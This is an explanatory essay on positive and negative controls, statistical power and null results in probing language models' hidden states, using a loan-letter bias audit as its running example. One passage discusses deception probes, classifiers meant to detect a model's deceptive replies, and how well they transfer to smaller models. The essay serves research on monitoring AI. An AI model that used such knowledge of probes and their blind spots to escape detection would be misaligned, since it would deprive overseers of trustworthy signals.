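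Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for information in hidden states that the logit lens misses. The logit lens passes a hidden state directly through the model's own output step. Nadaf tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states of prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for prompts without them, and added the difference to the model's hidden states to make it do the task. Nadaf also tried to read the answer from the middle layers with the logit lens.

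In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the added vector made the model do the task with more than 10 percent accuracy, although the logit lens found the answer with no more than 10 percent accuracy at any layer. A small neural network, checked against random labels, recovered the answers in five of these ten cases. No method Nadaf tried recovered them in the other five.

The logit lens passed on most of the tasks, so an auditor who had used one of those as her control would have wrongly trusted it on the five where the network found something. This is good evidence that a reading method can work for one property and miss another in the same model. It is weaker evidence of nonlinear encoding, because the logit lens can only read directions that the model uses to choose its output and is therefore more restricted than a trained linear probe. On another five tasks, every method failed,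 but the hidden states may not have contained the answer. Nadaf read them before adding the vector, when the model might not yet have computed it.

The auditor could switch to a more flexible probe, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that an unrestricted probe may succeed because of its own power rather than what the hidden states contain. She would also have to use the new probe in both the control and the audit, and with only 300 letters, flexible probes tend to detect less. Narrowing the verdict would be simpler. She could report only that class is not linearly readable from the averaged hidden states of the middle layer, which would not require assuming that the model encodes class in the same form as the control property. The bank may find this verdict less useful, because a model could still use information that a linear probe cannot read.

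### Evidence for the transport assumption

To meet these conditions, an auditor can look for evidence that the differences between the loan letters and the insurance letters don't affect her pipeline. She doesn't have to prove that the letters are alike in every respect. She can look for this evidence in three ways.

The auditor can run several different controls, but passing many of them is not very informative in itself. If a pipeline passes n controls drawn at random from some population of domains, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate in that population is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63 percent after three passes and 26 percent after ten. The auditor also doesn't draw her controls at random, and class in loan letters may be unlike any of them. The controls are more informative if each one varies a condition that she has reason to worry about. One property might appear in a single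 phrase near the start of a letter and another in the tone of the whole letter. If the pipeline finds both, the location of the clues becomes a less plausible explanation for the null result on class. Ten controls on openly stated opinions would not have this effect.

She can also run a control on the audited texts. If the loan application form records whether each applicant is self-employed, she can probe the same loan letters for self-employment. She would choose the letters so that about 90 contain a clue to it. The moral directions at OLMo-3's decision token and Pradhan and Goley's methodology probe were controls of this kind.

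Finally, the auditor can plant a signal in the audited domain. *CleanScore* did this by training models on some of the benchmark questions it was auditing. Its error margins account for the choice of questions, but mostly not for variation between training runs. For the loan letters, the auditor doesn't need to train the model. She could take letters that contain no clue to social class and add a sentence to 90 of them mentioning, for example, a grandfather's work as a miner or a holiday at the family's second home.

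| Condition | Children, in insurance letters | Self-employment, in loan letters | Planted signs of class, in loan letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, layer and pooling | Same as the audit | Same | Same |
| Texts | Similar | Same | Same except for the added sentences |
| Property | Different | Different | Same |
| Clues | Written by customers | Written by customers | Written by the auditor |

The self-employment control removes most of the doubts about length, format and corrections, but the model may still encode self-employment in a different form from class. The planted sentences address that doubt because the auditor changes only the text, so the form of encoding still comes from the model. If she instead added a direction to the hidden states, she would be choosing the form of encoding, and a linear probe would find that direction even if the model never encodes class that way.

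Planted sentences, like the template sentences in Hai and Li's experiments, are likely to be clearer and more alike than what applicants write. The auditor should therefore have several people write the sentences, and use different wordings in the training and test letters. If the pipeline finds class in the altered letters, it can detect class when a letter mentions it outright. It might still miss class in the unaltered letters if the model infers it from something subtler, such as how formally an applicant writes to a bank.

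## Reading the audit and the control together

The conclusions the auditor can give the bank depend on both of her scores, the pass on the insurance letters (0.72) and the null result for class on the new loan letters (0.52).

| Audit | Positive control | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Passed | A probe can decode the property from these hidden states, unless a confound or a fault explains the score |
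| Found | Failed | The same, but she has to explain why the pipeline missed the control |
| Not found | Passed | The model probably does not encode the property as clearly as the control property where she looked, if the pass carries over |
| Not found | Failed | Nothing about the model |

Her own results belong in the third row. If the insurance control had failed, she could not have concluded anything about class, because a pipeline that misses a property the model is known to represent could also have missed class. Hai and Li write that when an audit has too little power, auditors should say that it was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

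A failed positive control weakens a positive finding much less than a null one. Suppose the class probe had scored 0.80 and the insurance control only 0.55. Poor sensitivity cannot explain the class probe's score, which is more than six standard deviations above chance, and the control might have failed because the model does not keep information about children in its middle layer. But the failure would still be a reason to look for a confound. The auditor matched the insurance letters for length but not the loan letters, so a pipeline that can detect little except length would produce this pair of scores.

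Low power weakens a positive finding that barely reaches significance. In her first set of loan letters, an ideal probe's expected score would have been below the threshold for a finding even with fifteen unmistakable clues, so any finding would have overstated the signal.

### Adding a negative control

The auditor could also run the pipeline on the cookery recipes, which contain no information about their authors' birthdays. The table shows what happens to each claim.

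| Audit | Positive control | Recipes near 0.5 | Recipes well above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Passed | Claim stands, and a general fault is less likely | No claim until she finds the fault |
| Found | Failed | Claim stands, with the same need for an explanation | No claim until she finds the fault |
| Not found | Passed | Claim stands | Claim stands only if the fault did not produce the pass |
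| Not found | Failed | No claim | No claim |

A failed negative control can affect the third row because it casts doubt on the positive control. If the pipeline scored 0.70 on the recipes, its 0.72 on the insurance letters would no longer show that it had found the parents. If it scored 0.60 on the recipes, just outside the range she expects from chance, she should check her test, but the 0.72 would still be hard to dismiss.

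An audit that runs many tests can still produce false findings when it has one good negative control. Hai and Li found that 24 uncorrected tests on pure noise produced at least one false finding 83 to 95 percent of the time. With their wider margin for chance and a stricter threshold for each test, the rate fell to 3 percent or less in the settings they simulated most often. An auditor who probes 24 layers and reports the best one needs a negative control whose result is also the best of 24 layers.

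### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a null result should move the auditor. Let S be the hypothesis that the model encodes class at the strength she cares about, and N a null result. Then

P(S | N) = P(S)(1 − power) / [P(S)(1 − power) + (1 − P(S))(1 − f)]

where f is the false-positive rate. Suppose that she starts with even odds, that f is 5 percent, and that 30 percent of her letters contain a faint clue. If she tests an ideal probe on 100 held-out letters, its power is about 0.40.

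If 200 such audits were run, 100 on models that encode class and 100 on models that do not, they would miss class in 60 of the first hundred and correctly report a null result in 95 of the second. Of the 155 null results, 60 would come from models that encode class, so a null result would lower the probability of S from 0.50 to 60/155, or about 0.39. With 400 held-out letters, the power is about 0.88. The audits would miss class in 12 of the first hundred, and a null result would lower the probability to 12/107, or about 0.11.

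This calculation takes the power for granted, although the auditor has only seen her pipeline work on insurance letters. Let t be the probability that, if the model encodes class, the pipeline is as sensitive to it as the control suggests. If the pipeline is blind to class instead, it reports a finding only by chance, at the rate f. Her effective power is then

t × power + (1 − t) × f

If t is 0.7, the power falls from 0.88 to 0.63, and the probability of S after a null result rises from 0.11 to 0.28.

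| Loan letters | Power | P(S) after a null result, t = 1 | P(S) after a null result, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of 300, fifteen faint clues | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| First set of 300, fifteen clear clues | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 100 held out, 30 percent with faint clues | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| New set of 300, 90 faint clues | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 400 held out, 30 percent with faint clues | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

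More letters cannot remove the doubt about transport. Even with a power of 1, the probability stays at 0.23 if t is 0.7. Beyond a certain point, planting signs of class in the loan letters would help the auditor more than collecting another thousand letters, because it should raise t.

The answer also depends on which S she has in mind. Her score of 0.72 on the insurance letters is close to the 0.75 that an ideal probe would reach with 90 clear clues, so the model apparently encodes children clearly. If S is that the model encodes class just as clearly, her power on the new loan letters is above 0.99, and the null result leaves S with a probability of about 0.01, or 0.23 with t at 0.7. If S is that the model has only a faint trace of class, the same result leaves S with a probability of 0.33 or 0.39. She can therefore say with some confidence that the model does not encode class as clearly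 as it encodes children, but not that it has no trace of class.

The conclusion depends on the prior. Language models learn from text full of social distinctions, so the auditor might reasonably start with a prior of 90 percent. A null result from a test with a power of 0.88 would then lower her estimate only to 53 percent, and with a power of 0.40, only to 85 percent. She should report the power and the false-positive rate so that the bank can apply its own prior.

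An error in the false-positive rate f matters more for positive findings than for null ones. Hai and Li measured a false-positive rate of 7 to 11 percent on noise for a nominal 5 percent test that ignored the extra variation from cross-validation. With a power of 0.40, raising f from 5 to 11 percent lowers the probability of S after a positive result from 0.89 to 0.78, but raises it after a null result only from 0.39 to 0.40.

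Calling a result null also discards information, because it treats a score of 0.52 like a score of 0.45. For the first set of letters with fifteen clear clues, a score of 0.52 is almost as likely under S as without it. Using the score itself gives a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 from knowing only that the result was null.

### Models that do not report changes to their own computation

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows what makes a null result informative. The study tests whether language models can detect changes to their internal computation. Ferrara changed hidden states at layer 16 while a model processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs, Ferrara also asked whether anything had changed, but left the hidden states unaltered.

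None of the eight open models clearly distinguished the real changes from the shams. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, the AUC was 0.5007. The models might have been unable to report the changes. Two less interesting possibilities were that the changes left no trace to report, or that the scoring could not register a correct report. Ferrara tested each of these two with a separate control.

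Ferrara trained linear probes to tell altered hidden states from unaltered ones, using 144 examples for training and 48 for testing. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified 46 of the 48 correctly, an accuracy of 0.958 and a margin of 0.458 over chance. The probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 classified 36 correctly, a margin of 0.250. Ferrara then refitted each probe 200 times on shuffled labels. The refitted probes' margins had a standard deviation of about 0.07, 95 percent of them were no higher than 0.125, and none reached the margin of the real probe.

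At layers 20 and 24, probes for both models made no errors on the 48 test examples, so the trace had not faded closer to the models' output. Ferrara's rules exclude any site where the probe's margin is near zero, because a model's failure to report a trace means little if there was no trace to report. This exclusion is fair because it depends on the probe and not on the model's output. But it can also remove sites with a weak trace, which would look like chance with 48 test examples.

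For the second control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes, training it on 400 directions and testing it on 100 new ones. It correctly reported all 100 changes and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs. The paper gives its sensitivity as d′ = 5.15, where d′ is the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after converting both to positions on a normal curve. This value mostly reflects how many trials were run. A perfect rate has no finite position on the curve, so the standard correction replaces 100 percent with 99.5 percent and 0 percent with 0.5 percent, and every perfect score on 100 trials of each kind gives 5.15. Ferrara's other summary, that the true error rate is probably below about 3 percent, is more useful.

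Together, the two checks make a strong case that Qwen's yes-or-no answers left out information that its hidden states contained. The case is weaker for the other models, because the probe results cover only two of the eight models and the fine-tuning result covers only Qwen. The fine-tuned model also learned to report just one kind of change, in which a random direction replaces the hidden states at the first three tokens, so its success may not carry over to every change in the study. Neither check is a cross-domain control in the sense used here, but both serve the same purpose.

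Ferrara also reports how large the effect could be, given the data, which is more useful than saying that it was not significant. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, limits the advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points of AUC. This limit accounts for sampling error but not scoring choices. Ferrara dropped pairs in which the software could not read one of the model's answers. Counting those answers as "no change" moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, about thirty times the original estimate in magnitude. The effect still looks far too small to be useful, but the 0.15-point limit overstates how precisely it was measured.

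The null result also applies only to the yes-or-no answer. Qwen answered "no change" in every readable run, but its mean stated confidence was lower when there had been a change (0.62) than in the sham runs (0.86). Stated confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647.

The loan-letter auditor can set a similar limit on the AUC. Her score of 0.52 has a standard deviation of about 0.047, so the one-sided 95 percent upper limit is about 0.60. An ideal probe would score that high if about 31 of the 300 letters contained an unmistakable clue. The new set contains 90 clues, so her data rule out a clear encoding of all of them, but not of a third of them.

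### When a control fails its own pass mark

One of Ferrara's controls failed because the largest margin among the shuffled probes, in either direction, exceeded the release's fixed limit of 0.1 for both models. The largest margins for the two models were 0.125 and 0.104 with five shuffles, and 0.229 and 0.208 with 200.

The criterion is at fault because the largest of many random numbers tends to grow as researchers draw more of them, so estimating chance more carefully makes this test harder to pass. With a standard deviation of 0.07, even a sound pipeline would fail more than half the time with five shuffles and almost always with 200. Ferrara instead compares the real margin with the distribution of shuffled margins, and both probes pass easily. The released files still contain the failed flag, and the paper explains it. Changing the criterion is legitimate because the argument against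 the old one would hold whatever the real probes had scored.

A near miss is harder to handle when the pass mark has no obvious flaw. In a forum post, one researcher described testing whether deception probes work on smaller models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for such probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. The researcher ran Apollo's published dialogues through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Before going further, the researcher required an AUC of at least 0.94 on a role-playing dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the probe scored 0.9365.

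This is one person's report. The check tests the same property as the main experiment, so it is not a cross-domain control. But any auditor with a fixed pass mark could face the same decision.

The auditor could stop, which is the safest choice if the fault suggested by the failure could also explain the main result. Here it probably could not. In the main result, probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had a mean AUC of 0.468. If the code had been reading the wrong hidden states, the control should have scored near 0.5 too. The control fell short by only 0.0035, compared with a drop of more than 0.4 in the main result.

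She could also proceed and report the failure, as the researcher did, so that readers can judge the shortfall for themselves. With 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, an AUC near 0.94 has a standard error of roughly 0.014. The probe fell short of the threshold by a quarter of that, and a pipeline whose true AUC was exactly 0.94 would fail about half the time.

The last option is to change the pass mark. If an auditor lowers it to 0.93 after seeing a result of 0.9365, the control is no longer a real test. She could fairly argue that the original mark ignored sampling error, or that an 8-billion-parameter model may represent deception less clearly than one almost nine times its size. But she should then apply the new mark to new data and also report the first failure. Rahman and colleagues did much the same when they replaced their control for blue-whitish veil.

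Proceeding seems the best choice, although the pipeline had a fault. In a later post, the same researcher reported that the code had treated the second part of some training replies as a new message instead of a continuation. Correcting this on another model changed one transfer score only from 0.221 to 0.218. It is unknown whether the fault also lowered the control score. A control that almost passes can rule out a gross failure, but it gives little evidence about small ones, and the same is true of a control that barely passes.

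A graded control yields a detection rate over many samples, so the verdict depends less on a difference of a few thousandths. This rate is also the statistical power that the auditor needs to apply Bayes' rule.

### Whether the model uses the property

None of the four combinations shows that the model uses the property. Even if the finding were positive and both the positive and negative controls passed, the auditor would know only that a probe can decode class. The models in the CAD audit, for example, encoded geometric relations that they mostly failed to name when asked.

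Deleting the probe's direction does not settle the question either, because the property can survive the deletion. *Refit the Probe* illustrates this with a hidden state that contains a property y twice:

h = (y, y)

If a representation stores y in two entries, a probe that reads the first fails after someone sets that entry to zero, but a new probe can still read y from the second. The model's performance drops sharply if it relies on the first entry, but stays the same if it relies on the second, even though it needs y. Because y is still available in both cases, neither result shows how the model would perform without it.

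The small models in the study behaved in both ways. On a task about nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced a model's accuracy by close to a third, while a refitted probe remained perfect. On the odd-or-even task, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, and a refitted probe on one model scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion.

The paper therefore repeats the deletion. It fits a probe, removes the probe's direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a limit. It then deletes all of these directions from the running model and compares the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. The random directions are a negative control, and the refitted probe checks whether the deletion worked.

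On the odd-or-even task, this reversed the conclusion. The pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy above chance, respectively, but lost less than 3 percent under random deletions. The directions were clearly important to the task, although deleting any one of them had seemed harmless.

This test has limits too. For the pretrained models, the procedure brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so in most runs a probe could still read some of the information. On the bracket task, the procedure removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in the small models, and deleting 100 random dimensions was also very destructive. The comparison is more convincing at 32 dimensions, where one model lost 83 percent to the targeted deletion and 4 percent to the random one. In one run on the odd-or-even task, the probe fell to chance after 23 deletions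 and the model lost nothing. The model may have held the information in a nonlinear form or at another layer.

After each deletion, the loan-letter auditor would also have to decide whether a refitted probe had fallen to chance. With 300 letters, a score of 0.55 could mean that the information about class was gone or that a weak trace remained, so her test of whether the model uses that information would depend on another null result with limited power. She could learn more about the bank's concern by changing the clue in a letter, for example from a boarding school to a local one, and comparing the model's assessments. That would show whether the clue affects the outcome, but not which hidden states carry the effect.

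### What to report

Many audits describe their controls too briefly for a reader to work out which row of the table applies. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* recommends reporting the error rates of the rule that the audit actually used. Its own positive control succeeded in all 22 cases, but the power of its full rule remained unknown. In *CleanScore*, an audit with 200 questions and another 200 for comparison detected a planted ten-point advantage 13 percent of the time on one benchmark and 36 percent on another, so the researchers planned a larger audit.

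An audit should report:

- how the auditors knew the right answer in the control, and how the control differs from the audit in its texts, token position, layer, sample size and prompts;
- every control they ran, with its score, its uncertainty and the pass mark they set beforehand, including any control that failed or that they replaced;
- the power of the complete decision rule at several signal strengths, and their reasons for expecting it to carry over to the audited domain;
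- the false-positive rate of the complete pipeline on data with nothing to find, and how many tests they ran;
- the individual scores from the null distribution as well as the p-value, as *Excess Separability* recommends, so that others can apply a different test without rerunning the pipeline;
- what they had decided, before the run, that each combination of results would mean;
- for a null result, the largest signal that the data cannot rule out;
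- whether they claim that the property is decodable, that the model learned it, or that the model uses it.
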